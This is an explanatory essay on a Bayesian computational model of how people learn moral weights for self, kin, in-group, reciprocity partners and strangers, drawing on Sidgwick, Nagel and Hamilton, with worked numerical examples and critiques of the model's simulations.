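# Learning a common-sense moral theory: how agents might acquire the trade-offs between self, family, group and strangers

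## The problem of learning whose welfare counts for how much

A welfare trade-off is a choice that makes one person better off at the expense of another. For example, a man with one job to fill may have to choose between his brother and a stranger who would do it better. His choice also affects the people who rely on the work. Most trade-offs are smaller, such as whether to spend an evening on a friend or oneself, or money on one's children or a charity. People settle them by common-sense morality, the ordinary view that one may favour oneself and owes more to family, friends and group than to strangers, but still owes strangers something. How much one owes to each varies from person to person and from society to society. A child has to learn the local trade-offs from whatever it happens to see, and so would a machine that people expected to judge as they do.

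Societies differ widely on whether people should favor relatives when hiring. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) use this case in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* to introduce the main formal model of this kind of learning. They write that people in some societies treat a preference for kin as corruption (nepotism), while people in others treat it as an obligation and expect a man who passes over his brother to explain why. In *Corruption and “Sharing Nigeria’s Cake”*, John Campbell reports a Nigerian friend's view that an office-holder who cannot find his brother a government job has failed both his family and the society around it. Campbell adds that an American official who does find his brother a government job risks jail.

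The contrast is weaker than the anecdote suggests. Campbell himself notes that many Nigerians see the matter as Americans do. In 2005 and 2006, Afrobarometer (2012) asked some 25,400 people in 18 African countries, including Nigeria, about an official who gives a job to a relative without adequate qualifications. Of these, 74.9% called it wrong and punishable, 18.6% wrong but understandable, and only 4.6% not wrong at all. These figures are raw counts, pooled across countries that may differ a good deal. An unqualified relative is also easier to turn away than a competent brother competing with a slightly better stranger, and the survey recorded what people told an interviewer was wrong, not what their relatives would hold against them. Still, hardly any respondents thought the act innocent, and "wrong but understandable" is the answer one would expect from people who feel both claims and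 give one more weight.

To make the idea of a heavier claim more exact, suppose the job is worth 10 units of welfare to whichever man gets it, and the public loses 5 if it goes to the official's brother, the weaker candidate. If the official counts everybody equally, he compares 10 for his brother with 15 for the stranger and the public together, and hires the stranger. If he counts his brother's welfare double, the comparison is 20 against 15, and he hires his brother. He prefers his brother at any weight above 1.5. Two officials who agree on every fact of the case can therefore hire different people because they give a brother's welfare different weights.

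### Common-sense morality in Sidgwick and Nagel

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, tried to record what people around him agreed they owed one another. His list starts with parents, spouse and children, then moves to other kin in a lesser degree, to benefactors and friends, and then to neighbours and fellow countrymen. Everyone else may expect small services that cause no inconvenience, and anyone in distress has a special claim. He added, with a "perhaps", that people owe more to their own race than to others. Sidgwick was recording opinion, and an accurate record of people's moral opinions can include some they should not hold.

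Sidgwick found four grounds of duty behind the list: a tie that nobody chose, such as kinship and usually citizenship; a tie that people entered by choice, such as friendship; a service received; and a special need. He admitted that they overlap. Grown children, for example, might owe their parents help because of the relationship itself or because of the years of care. If a parent was cruel or neglectful, only the relationship remains as a ground. Sidgwick thought most people would still recognize some claim based on kinship alone, but would find it hard to agree on how strong it was.

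Sidgwick had trouble throughout with how much weight each claim should get. He observed that people seem to condemn both a parent who gives up important work, which perhaps nobody else can do, to leave the children a little more money, and a parent who brings the children close to starvation to perfect an invention. But they seem to have no clear principle for finding the right point in between. His discussion of more distant relatives comes close to the hiring case. Some people thought that cousins had a right to help in any need, but he found it just as common to hold that kinship should only break a tie between equals, so that a promising stranger comes before an unpromising cousin. Later in the book, he could find no self-evident limit to the duties of affection. People agree far more about the order of claims than about their size, and the order alone does not determine who gets the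 job. Two officials who put weights of 1.2 and 2 on their brothers both rank brothers before strangers, but with the numbers above, only the second hires his brother.

About a century later, Thomas Nagel sorted the same body of opinion by the kinds of reasons it contains. As a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) explains his basic distinction, a reason is agent-neutral if one can state it in general form without referring back to the person who has it. For example, anyone has a reason to do something that would reduce the misery in the world. A reason is agent-relative if the statement has to mention that person, as when the act would serve *his* interest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take their epigraph from a passage in Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* in which common sense includes both kinds. People may live their own lives (autonomy), but they should give special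 consideration to certain others (obligation) and have some concern for the general good (neutral values), and they must treat the people they deal with decently (deontology).

Nagel had given an earlier version in a 1979 lecture for the Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), which uses examples to separate reasons everyone shares from reasons that belong mainly to one person. Everyone has a reason to want someone's headache to stop. A woman who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a strong reason to practise, but other people have little reason, if any, to care whether she does. Autonomy has limits, though. Someone who has one dose of painkiller and shares a room with a stranger in much worse pain should give the stranger the dose.

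In the lecture Nagel had only three headings, and he put personal ties under autonomy, alongside projects and ambitions. The later book gives them a heading of their own. This matters for the brother's claim. If it belongs with the official's own projects, the official may favour him but may also drop the matter. If it is an obligation, the official owes his brother something whether he feels like it or not. The hiring case depends mostly on obligation, but according to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, Nagel was less sure of obligation than of the other agent-relative reasons, and thought that a purely agent-neutral ethics might be able to account for it.

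Deontological reasons are hard to capture with any set of weights on people's welfare. Nagel imagines a driver who has crashed on a deserted road and needs a car to get his badly injured passengers to hospital. The only person who could lend him one has locked herself in the bathroom, and he could probably make her give up the keys by twisting her small grandchild's arm. No plausible weight on the child's welfare would make a sore arm a greater harm than what the passengers face, yet most people feel a strong reason not to twist it. In the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Nagel also suggests that deontological reasons may include a requirement of even-handedness, and one of his examples is unfair treatment by someone in an official role. In the hiring case, then, a person who condemns the nepotist may care about brothers a great deal and simply think that public office forbids acting on it,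 so the condemnation is weak evidence that they give kin a low weight.

### Why memorising cases is not enough

A child could not learn whose welfare counts for how much by memorizing a verdict for every pair of people whose interests might clash. A village of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, and one newcomer adds another 100. The child will never see most of these pairs clash, the stakes change from one occasion to the next, and many of her choices as an adult will involve people she has not yet met.

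The child needs something that applies to kinds of people. Here, a principle is a type of relationship that gives her a reason to count someone's welfare: the person is herself, is kin, belongs to her group, has helped her before, is known for helping others, or is simply a person. A weight is how much a principle counts relative to the others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a weighted set of principles a moral theory, though they grant that people's moral thinking has other parts. Once she has a weight for each of these six principles, the child can judge between two strangers on her first day in a new town, as long as she can tell what relationship each has to her.

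These numbers are hard to learn because adults seldom state their principles, let alone the weights. More often, the same paper reports, children are rewarded or punished for what they do, and see adults make decisions and pass judgment. If a girl's father is the official and hires her uncle, she sees the hire but not the weight behind it. On the numbers above, any weight over 1.5 would explain the hire, whether 1.6 or 100. Her father might instead count everyone equally and wrongly believe that her uncle is the better candidate, or he might dread what the relatives will say, or have chosen carelessly. Her uncle is also kin, a member of the same group and quite possibly someone who once lent her father money, so the hire does not reveal which tie counted (Sidgwick's puzzle about parents again). Praise and blame are ambiguous too. A scolding for not sharing with a cousin could be about cousins,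 sharing or having guests in the house.

Further cases narrow the range of possible weights. If the father later turns his brother away from a post where the public would lose 15, then 10 times his weight on the brother must be less than 25, so the weight must be under 2.5. Together the two decisions place it between 1.5 and 2.5, provided that he judged the candidates correctly and nothing else changed. The learner has to allow for such errors and changes every time, while estimating several weights at once from a handful of observations. Linguists and philosophers use the term "poverty of the stimulus" for the gap between such thin data and the rich competence that children end up with.

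### What natural selection supplies

A learner may start out already caring about some people. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how natural selection can favour helping relatives even when the helper has fewer offspring as a result. A gene that disposes its bearer to help will spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has a copy of the same gene by common descent. Suppose that helping means the helper has one fewer child and the recipient raises three more. Between full brothers *r* is 1/2, so *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the disposition spreads. Between first cousins *r* is 1/8, so *rb* is 0.375, and the disposition does not spread.

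Helping non-relatives can also benefit the helper. In direct reciprocity, the person helped is likely to return the favour; in indirect reciprocity, the return comes from third parties who have seen or heard of the help. In *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, Max Kleiman-Weiner calls it a robust result of evolutionary game theory that both can sustain cooperation. But he notes that the winning strategies in the usual models, such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), belong to one game with a fixed set of moves. An agent that has evolved to cooperate in that game has acquired nothing it could use when dividing money with someone, so this amounts to memorising cases on an evolutionary timescale. Kleiman-Weiner instead gave simulated agents the ability to infer what others want from what they do, and a preference for cooperating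 with agents who have the same strategy. Cooperation then evolved even when no two interactions were alike. Selection could therefore plausibly produce a general concern for people who reciprocate, which fits Sidgwick's remark that people seem to recognise a duty to return benefits wherever morality exists.

None of this determines the weights that a society teaches. Full brothers are related by a half in both Nigeria and the United States, whatever their neighbours expect of them. Expectations can also change over time while relatedness stays the same. Sidgwick noted that people not long before his own time thought a childless man morally bound to leave his money to his collateral relatives, whereas his contemporaries thought the man could do as he liked with it unless a brother or sister was poor. Children's development supports the same conclusion. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite evidence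 that young children already favour people by group membership and past conduct, but start combining these considerations as their own culture does only when they are older.

### Three separate questions

People easily confuse three questions: which weights people hold, how they came to hold them, and which weights are right. Sidgwick drew nearly the same distinctions for moral intuitions, asking whether they exist, where they come from (the "psychogonical" question) and whether they are valid. He answered the first by introspection, but warned that people often mistake blind impulses, or opinions they have heard all their lives, for self-evident truths. That is a good reason to prefer measurements of what people choose over introspection. Explaining where the weights come from requires learning experiments, comparisons between societies and models of the learner. A model could explain perfectly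 how the official's daughter comes to favour her relatives without settling whether she should.

Sidgwick also argued that explaining the origin of a moral judgment does not settle whether it is valid. Every belief has causes, including the beliefs one would use to check the others, so having a cause cannot by itself discredit a moral judgment. A critic has to show that causes of that particular kind tend to produce error. Sidgwick also rejected the idea that a moral faculty must be trustworthy because it was present in the mind from the start. By this reasoning, Hamilton's rule does not justify the official who hires his brother, and it counts against the official only if someone can show that selection for helping kin tends to give people false beliefs about what they owe their relatives.

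## A formal model of moral theories and how they are inferred

The hiring example treated the official's regard for his brother as a number, or weight, but left open how it would combine with his regard for himself, his friends and the public. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine these weights in a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how much an agent wants it. A learner can watch what other people choose and infer which weights would have led them to choose it. A separate part of the model describes how learners set their own weights, by moving them towards those of the people they value (external alignment) or towards their own attachments (internal alignment).

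### From welfare to utility

The formula starts from welfare. R(i) stands for how well off person *i* is in a given outcome, expressed as one number. An agent who cares only about herself has what the paper calls a level-0 moral theory, in which her utility simply equals her welfare:

U₀(i) = R(i)

Such an agent never gives up a little so that somebody else can gain a lot. She also has no way to choose between two candidates for a job if neither choice affects her. A level-1 theory adds other people:

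U₁(i) = (1 − γ) × U₀(i) + γ × Σ α(i, j) × U₀(j)

The sum runs over everyone except *i*. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, divides *i*'s concern between herself and others, and α(i, j) (alpha) is how much person *j* counts within the others' share. This utility is recursive, meaning it includes the utilities of other agents. The paper describes an agent with γ at 0.5 as weighing her own utility equally with other people's, but that holds only for a person whose α is 1. Someone with an α of 0.5 would count half as much as she does.

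Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues interpret welfare broadly. It can include pleasure and harm, but also achievement, knowledge, liberty or income, and the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people. Their model still requires all of these to be measured on a single scale. They concede that people sometimes act as if there were several kinds of value that cannot be converted into one another, and that a child has to learn what counts as a benefit. Their simulated learner avoids this second problem because it is given what each option is worth to each person. A girl who sees her father spend a Saturday painting his brother's house does not have this information. If he likes painting, he gave up little, and his choice reveals little about how much he values his brother.

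### Six principles in place of a list of people

An agent in the model derives each α from her relationship to the person concerned:

α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + Σ w(p) × f(p, i, j)

Here *p* stands for a principle and w(p) for the weight she puts on it, while f(p, i, j) is 1 if that kind of relationship holds between the two people and 0 otherwise. Her weights are positive and sum to one. The term φ (phi) is an attachment, a feeling for or against *j* in particular that the principles do not account for. So α is the attachment plus the weights of whichever principles apply. The weight on self instead determines γ, which equals 1 minus that weight.

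The six principles are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity and indirect reciprocity. The in-group can be defined by any affiliation the culture treats as morally relevant, such as religion, nationality or gender. Direct reciprocity links two people, such as friends or neighbours, while indirect reciprocity links all the members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends or people who work for the same organisation. If Ann has a reciprocal tie with Ben and Ben has one with Carl, Ann and Carl may still be strangers. But if all three belong to the cooperative community, each has a reason to give weight to the welfare of the other two. Agents in the model value a friend's welfare directly, because he is a friend, rather than calculating what they will get back.

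Most of Sidgwick's grounds of duty have a counterpart in the model. Kin and in-group correspond to ties that nobody chose, and direct reciprocity corresponds to friendship and services received. Special need has no counterpart and can enter only through welfare, since a starving man gains more from a meal than a well-fed one does.

Because *f* is either 1 or 0, a cousin counts either as much as a brother or not as kin at all, whereas Sidgwick's contemporaries thought they owed less to more distant relatives. *f* also doesn't depend on the situation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a parent who may usually favour her own child but owes all the children the same care when she is a school chaperone. The formula cannot represent that difference, or the view that an official may favour his brother at home but not at work. It also leaves out merit, effort and punishment, where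 what people owe someone should be proportional to what he has done.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, tested a richer model of relationships. In their model, a relationship can fall anywhere on a scale from formal (0) to intimate (1). The more intimate two people are, the less discomfort they feel at acts that expose them to each other, such as biting into the same burrito. In the simplest version of the formula, an intimacy of 0.9 removes nine-tenths of the discomfort. An observer can then infer the relationship from the act. Two people who share a burrito when they could easily have cut it in half are probably close. If the food truck was about to close and had only one burrito left, sharing it is much weaker evidence that they are close.

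In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories about everyday situations, and the model captured their inferences about what two people wanted, what physical obstacles they faced and how close they were. The results show that people infer from behaviour how close a relationship is, in degrees, and take the circumstances into account, which a learner with fixed yes-or-no labels for kin and group cannot do. The results do not show that people hold graded versions of the six principles, because the experiments were about closeness, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from concern for another's welfare. Coworkers, for example, can be strongly invested in each other's success and still keep things formal.

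### A worked example

Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.4 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.15 on her in-group, and 0.05 each on all people, direct reciprocity and indirect reciprocity. She has no attachments or reciprocal ties. Her γ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The weights on kin, in-group and all people apply to a relative in her in-group, whose α is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5. Only the weight on all people applies to an out-group stranger, whose α is 0.05. In her utility, a unit of her own welfare counts for 0.4, a unit of the relative's for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and a unit of the stranger's for 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

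If helping lowers her welfare by 10 units, she loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of utility. Helping the relative increases her utility overall if the relative's benefit exceeds 4 / 0.3, or about 13 units. For the stranger, the benefit must exceed 4 / 0.03, or about 133 units.

| Person she could help | α | Value to her of one unit of that person's welfare | Benefit that justifies a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
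| Relative in the in-group | 0.50 | 0.30 | over 13 |
| Relative outside the in-group | 0.35 | 0.21 | over 19 |
| Unrelated in-group member | 0.20 | 0.12 | over 33 |
| Out-group stranger | 0.05 | 0.03 | over 133 |

Benefits add up across people. A gain of one unit for each of ten strangers counts as much as a gain of one unit for one in-group relative, and she would give up 10 units if enough strangers, in this case 134, each gained one. Even a small weight on all people can therefore determine her choice when enough of them are affected.

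When her own welfare is not at stake, γ does not affect the comparison, and only the ratios between the αs matter. Suppose she is the official in the hiring case, and the other candidate and the public all belong to her in-group. She counts her brother 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times as much as any of them, so she hires him when the public would lose 5 and is indifferent when it would lose 15. If the others were all out-group strangers, she would count her brother ten times as much as any of them.

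A higher weight on self reduces concern for others in two ways. It lowers γ and, since the weights sum to one, leaves less for the other principles. Suppose the woman's weight on herself doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and her other weights shrink in proportion, to a third of what they were. The in-group relative's α falls to about 0.17 and γ falls to 0.2, so the benefit that justifies a cost of 10 rises 18-fold, from 13 to 240. Without an attachment, nobody can count for as much as the agent herself unless her weight on self is below about 0.38. Even at her original weight of 0.4, the woman would need an attachment, in addition to her principles, to value her own child's welfare as highly as her own.

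### Concern at one remove, and forbidden acts

In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues sketch some extensions of the utility function, one of which adds further levels. At level 2, an agent combines her own level-1 utility with the level-1 utilities of other people, so she cares to some extent about the people they care about. Suppose the woman's brother has married an out-group stranger, who counts as his kin but not as hers. Everyone has the weights above, and γ at the second level is 0.3, half its value at the first. At level 1, the benefit to her sister-in-law must reach 133 before the woman will help her at a loss of 10 to herself. At level 2, if only these three people exist, the benefit must reach about 56, because the woman now gives some weight to her brother's concern for his wife. They suggest that γ could shrink from level to level, so that friends of friends of friends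 hardly count.

Another extension bears on Nagel's driver and the grandchild's arm. It subtracts a penalty from the agent's level-0 utility:

U₀(i) = R(i) − δ × D(a)

D(a) is how badly the act *a* breaks a rule the agent cares about, and δ is how much she cares about such rules. An agent who values other people takes on some of their scruples, because their utilities include penalties for breaking rules.

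This gives the driver a reason to leave the child alone, but perhaps the wrong kind of reason, because enough injured passengers would always outweigh a finite penalty and justify twisting the child's arm. More oddly, the penalty is part of the agent's own level-0 utility, which is then multiplied by her weight on herself. With a weight of 0.4, a penalty of 20 lowers her utility by only 8, and an agent who put no weight on herself would ignore her own rules completely. For selfless agents to follow their rules, the penalty would have to be somewhere else in the formula.

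### From utility to choice

People do not always choose the option that their weights favour. They misjudge, or they hesitate between options that are nearly equal. The model allows for this with a standard rule from the study of choice:

probability of choosing *a* = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

EU is an option's expected utility, the average of the utilities it could lead to, each weighted by its probability. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available options. β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking that option.

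The simulations set β at 5. If the woman can give up 10 so that her in-group relative gains 14, helping is worth 0.3 × 14 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.2 more to her than doing nothing. Multiplying this by β gives 1, so the probability that she helps is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The probability would be 38% if the relative gained 13 and 92% if the relative gained 15. At 20, she would be almost certain to help.

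The rule also makes choices noisier when the stakes are small. If the woman could give up 1 so that her relative gained 1.4, the proportions would be the same as before, but she would help only about 52% of the time. So how consistently someone chooses depends on the size of the stakes as well as on β.

### Working back from choices to weights

The learner sees who chose, what the options were and which one the person took. Bayes' rule turns this into a judgment about weights:

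probability of the weights, given the choices ∝ probability of the choices, given the weights × prior probability of the weights

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right comes from the choice rule, and the second is how plausible the weights were before the learner saw any evidence.

Suppose a girl thinks it equally likely that her aunt has the weights in the worked example, with 0.3 on kin and 0.15 on the in-group, or has those two reversed. The aunt gives up 10 to help a cousin who belongs to the in-group. The girl can't learn from this which weights her aunt has, because the cousin's α is 0.5 either way. Later the aunt declines to give up 10 so that an unrelated in-group neighbour can gain 20. If kin has the larger weight, the neighbour's α is 0.2, and the aunt would almost always decline. If the in-group has the larger weight, his α is 0.35, helping comes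 out slightly ahead, and she would decline only about 27% of the time. The girl's confidence that kin has the larger weight therefore rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.27), or about 79%. A second refusal of the same kind would raise it to 93%.

The full calculation covers every possible set of six weights. Since all of a person's decisions depend on the same weights, the girl does not need to see the same dilemma repeatedly. Seeing her aunt refuse to help a neighbour also helps her predict how her aunt would divide an inheritance. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a learner could also use explicit statements such as "Family comes first!", which would mean that the weight on kin is larger than the others.

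The learner knows from the start who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but it has to infer who has a reciprocal tie with whom, together with the weights. Suppose the aunt gives up 10 so that an apparent out-group stranger can gain 70. If the two have no tie, the probability of this choice is less than 1 in 10,000 under the weights in the worked example. A tie of direct reciprocity would double the stranger's α to 0.1 and raise the probability to 73%. The girl might infer that the two are friends, or that she has underestimated how much her aunt cares about people in general. She can find out which is true by watching what her aunt does for other strangers.

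The learner sums the probability of the observed behaviour over all possible patterns of ties, weighting each pattern by its prior probability. Under the prior, direct ties are unlikely (although the published formula lacks the minus sign that would make them so), and each person has an even chance of belonging to the cooperative community.

There is no such step for other people's attachments. The paper acknowledges this problem in its discussion. If a man is kind to a few members of another group, he may care about everyone, or he may strongly favour his own group and happen to be fond of these few. Onlookers may not be able to tell which, and he may not know either.

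### What the group average adds

The learner also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights, which vary around a group average. It knows neither the individual weights nor the average, so it estimates both at once through hierarchical Bayesian inference. If the girl learns that several of her neighbours put a high weight on kin, she raises her estimate of the group average. She also raises her estimate for a neighbour she has never seen make a decision. As she sees more of that neighbour's choices, she relies less on the group average to estimate his weights.

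In practice, the learner repeatedly cycles through three steps, finding the best weights for each individual, then the best average for each group, then a plausible set of reciprocal ties. The spread of weights within each group is fixed in advance, although a more sophisticated learner could infer that members of some groups disagree more than members of others. The same structure could describe two societies with different averages, and *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) uses it to model answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare.

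Learning how people weigh moral principles means inferring fewer numbers than learning how much each person values each of the others. Among 20 people, there are 20 × 19 = 380 of these individual values, but only 20 × 6 = 120 weights if each person has six.

The true saving is smaller, because the learner also has to decide which of the 190 pairs among the 20 people have a direct tie, and who belongs to the cooperative community. These are yes-or-no questions, though, and most pairs have no direct tie. Attachments would add more to learn, since there could be one for every entry on the original list. So would degrees of closeness of the kind Chen and colleagues studied, if the learner had to estimate them separately for each pair.

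### What the simulated learner recovered

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 agents, in two groups of ten. Each agent had one relative, and most agents weighted kin and in-group heavily. The learner watched them make two kinds of decision. In one, an agent could do nothing or give up an amount A so that another agent gained A + B. In the other, it could give A to one agent or A + B to another, without losing anything itself. The program drew new amounts for each decision, with A averaging 10. In half of the decisions of the second kind, B was 0, so both candidates would gain the same amount and the choice directly revealed which one the agent preferred.

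The learner saw far more of the agents close to it, as a child would. Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, gives the number of decisions it saw from each agent after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. Added up, they come to:

| Agents observed | After 500 | After 1,000 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kin | 223 | 457 | 882 |
| Eight other in-group members | 212 | 423 | 860 |
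| Ten out-group members | 65 | 120 | 258 |

After 500 observations, the learner had seen about 26 decisions by each unrelated in-group member, but only six or seven by the average out-group member. It needed 2,000 observations to see about 26 decisions by each out-group member.

The estimates became more accurate with more observations. The learner quickly worked out the weights of its kin and the rest of its in-group, but remained quite uncertain about those of the out-group. It also identified the cooperative community quickly, but was slower and more prone to error with direct ties. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say this is because direct ties are rare. The learner also has more to infer about direct ties, since there are 190 pairs that might have one but only 20 agents who might belong to the community. It may seldom see a particular pair deal with each other, while everything an agent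 does for any other member of the community is evidence of that agent's membership.

They conclude that the learner can approximate other people's moral theories even from a few observations. "A few" is generous, since the smallest number they show is 500, or 25 per agent. They present the estimates as shaded grids without giving the size of the errors, so it is hard to tell how good the approximation was. They also don't run the same test on a learner without group averages, so it is unclear how much the hierarchy speeds up learning. The two groups held similar values in these simulations. A learner that assumed a single average for everybody might therefore have done just as well, or better, with the out-group, because it could have applied what it knew about its neighbours.

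The data were also rather clean. With the weights in the worked example and β at 5, about four in five offers to help an in-group relative would, if repeated, have had the same result at least nine times in ten. And the learner's assumptions were true, since it interpreted behaviour using the same formula, six principles and choice rule that had produced it. The simulation is good evidence that a learner with the right assumptions can solve the problem from biased data. Only experiments on people can establish whether children make those assumptions, or would manage if some of them were false, and the paper contains no such experiments.

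### Whether people infer weights in this way

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested part of the idea on people using binary dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying herself and a second player, who has no say. In their first experiment, 83 participants watched four computer-controlled characters make such choices and predicted each one's next choice. One character valued both players equally, one cared only about itself, one wanted the other player to lose, and one acted against its own interest. A single choice was seldom enough to identify a character. For example, the first three all took an option that gave the chooser 4 more and the other player 2 more.

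A model that placed each character's weights on continuous scales and updated them by Bayes' rule matched the participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives. Across this experiment and another in which people played each other, it also did better than over 15,000 models that sorted others into a fixed set of types. This supports the assumption that people think of others as having graded weights and revise their estimates after each choice. The games provide much less evidence about the rest of the 2017 model. They measured how much a player valued one other player, and participants were not asked to infer separate weights on kin, in-group and people in general, or the average weights of a society.

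Stanley and colleagues also ran simulations, which show that the learner's estimates are worse when choices are less consistent. After about 24 choices, the correlation between a chooser's true concern for the other player and the learner's estimate of it was 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent third of choosers, but only 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic third. Even the most consistent choosers, with the equivalent of a β of 2 and payoffs no larger than 5, were noisier than those from whom the 2017 learner learned successfully. The estimates still correlated fairly well with the true values, although this learner had far fewer weights to estimate.

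When people played each other, most put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. The woman in the worked example has a roughly similar ratio, valuing her own welfare about 13 times as much as an out-group stranger's, although the two formulas differ too much for an exact comparison. Stanley and colleagues selected their formula from 526 candidates. Its seven parameters allow for separate dislikes of being behind and being ahead, and the researchers found that people disliked being ahead more than being behind.

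The 2017 formula has no term for the gap between what two people have. Suppose a man gives money to a poorer stranger because he is uncomfortable with having more. A learner using the formula would conclude that he puts a high weight on all people, and would expect him to be just as generous to a stranger who is richer than he is. Seeing more gifts to poorer strangers would only make the learner more confident in this mistake. To correct its prediction, it would have to see him refuse to give to a richer stranger. Even then, it would settle on an intermediate weight, because the formula cannot represent his motive.

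## How a learner sets its own weights, and how a society's weights change

A learner can know which weights other people use without using them herself. A foreign auditor, for example, might learn to predict appointments in a ministry where officials hire their brothers, and still think the jobs should go to the best candidates. Inferring other people's weights therefore doesn't explain how a learner comes to have her own. To explain this, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give her two further motives, which they call meta-values because they are preferences about what to value. She wants her weights to be close to those of the people she values (external alignment) and to fit her feelings about particular people (internal alignment).

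### Moving towards the people one values

Under external alignment, the learner L gives a score to every set of weights she might adopt:

score(w) = − Σ α(L, i) × Σ (w(p) − wᵢ(p))²

The inner sum runs over the principles. For each one it takes the gap between the learner's weight and the weight she believes person *i* has, and squares it. The outer sum runs over people, and each person's total counts in proportion to α, which is how much the learner values that person at the moment. The score is highest when

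w(p) = Σ α(L, i) × wᵢ(p) / Σ α(L, i)

A learner sets her own weights to an average of other people's, in which the people she values more have more influence. If she values her mother three times as much as a neighbour, and her mother puts a weight of 0.3 on kin while the neighbour puts 0.1, she will settle on (3 × 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25.

A learner's α determines both whom she helps and whom she learns from, so each change in her weights also changes whose weights influence her next. Suppose the woman in the earlier worked example, who puts 0.3 on kin, 0.15 on her in-group and 0.05 on all people, has a daughter who starts with only an attachment of 1 to her mother. The girl knows eight unrelated members of her in-group and ten out-group strangers, all of whom put 0.15 on kin and 0.3 on their in-group. At first she values only her mother, so she copies her mother's weights exactly. With those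 weights, she also values the eight in-group members at 0.2 each and the strangers at 0.05 each. Her mother now counts for 1.5 and the other eighteen people for a total of 2.1, so in the next round the girl takes only about 42% of her weights from her mother. After a few more rounds, her weight on the in-group settles at about 0.25, closer to the 0.3 held by the other eighteen people than to her mother's 0.15. If her attachment had been 10, it would have settled at about 0.18.

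The simulations in the 2017 paper follow this pattern. Each of 20 learners had one caregiver. Learners who were weakly attached to their caregiver ended up near their group's average, while those who were strongly attached kept their caregiver's weights. In both cases they adopted the weights rather than the particular people someone else favoured, so a girl who adopts a neighbour's high weight on kin will favour her own brother, not the neighbour's.

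Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that praise and punishment could work in the same way. A scolding reveals something about the values of the person who gives it. If the girl loves that person, she moves her own values towards theirs. If a stranger scolds her, she may learn what the stranger cares about without coming to care about it herself.

A learner can also become attached to someone she admires outside the family. In another simulation, learners were attached to both their caregiver and a moral exemplar with high weights on all people and indirect reciprocity. Learners with a moderate attachment to the exemplar mixed the two sets of values, and those with a strong one took mostly the exemplar's. The paper gives Martin Luther King Jr. and Mother Teresa as examples of such exemplars. It also mentions demagogues, who persuade followers to put more weight on their own group at the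 expense of broader principles. The same formula applies to both, because a figure's influence in it depends on how attached people are to him, regardless of how wide his concern is. If learners attach themselves to whoever is successful or has high status, successful people's weights will spread, much as natural selection spreads the traits of those who leave the most offspring.

But if nobody a learner values puts a weight of more than 0.08 on all people, the averaging in external alignment cannot raise her own weight above 0.08. Over generations, averaging tends to shrink the differences between people's weights, and it cannot explain how a society comes to value outsiders whom hardly any of its members valued before.

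### Making principles fit a friendship

Internal alignment can take a learner outside the range of the people around her. It uses a different score:

score(w) = − Σ (α(L, i) − Σ w(p) × f(p, L, i))²

The first term in the brackets is how much the learner actually values person *i*, including any attachment. The second is how much she would value that person based on the proposed weights alone. She looks for the weights that minimize the squared differences between the two.

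Suppose a girl puts a weight of 0.5 on her in-group and 0.1 on all people. Both weights apply to members of her in-group, so she values them at 0.6, and she values outsiders at 0.1. She then forms an attachment of 0.4 to the only outsider she knows, whom she now values at 0.5. Weights of 0.1 on her in-group and 0.5 on all people fit these values exactly, without a special attachment to him. Under the new weights, an outsider she has never met counts for five times as much as before.

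The change is much smaller if she also knows outsiders she has no feelings about. If she knows four outsiders and one is a friend, she values the friend at 0.5 and the other three at 0.1 each. A single weight has to fit all four, and the best fit is the average of these values, 0.2. The weight in her principles is then 0.3 too low for the friend and 0.1 too high for each of the others.

| Outsiders she knows, including one friend | Weight on in-group | Weight on all people |
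|---|---|---|
| None yet befriended | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

These results come from a single update. If the girl with four outsiders repeated the calculation and her attachment stayed at 0.4, she would add it to the new weight of 0.2 and value her friend at 0.6. The average would rise to 0.3, then 0.4, and after five rounds she would place no weight on her in-group. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attachment is a feeling the principles do not account for, because any part they come to account for should no longer count as attachment. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the attachments by hand and do not model how they form or fade. In their simulations of whole societies, external alignment moves the learner back towards the people around her, and she settles where the two effects balance.

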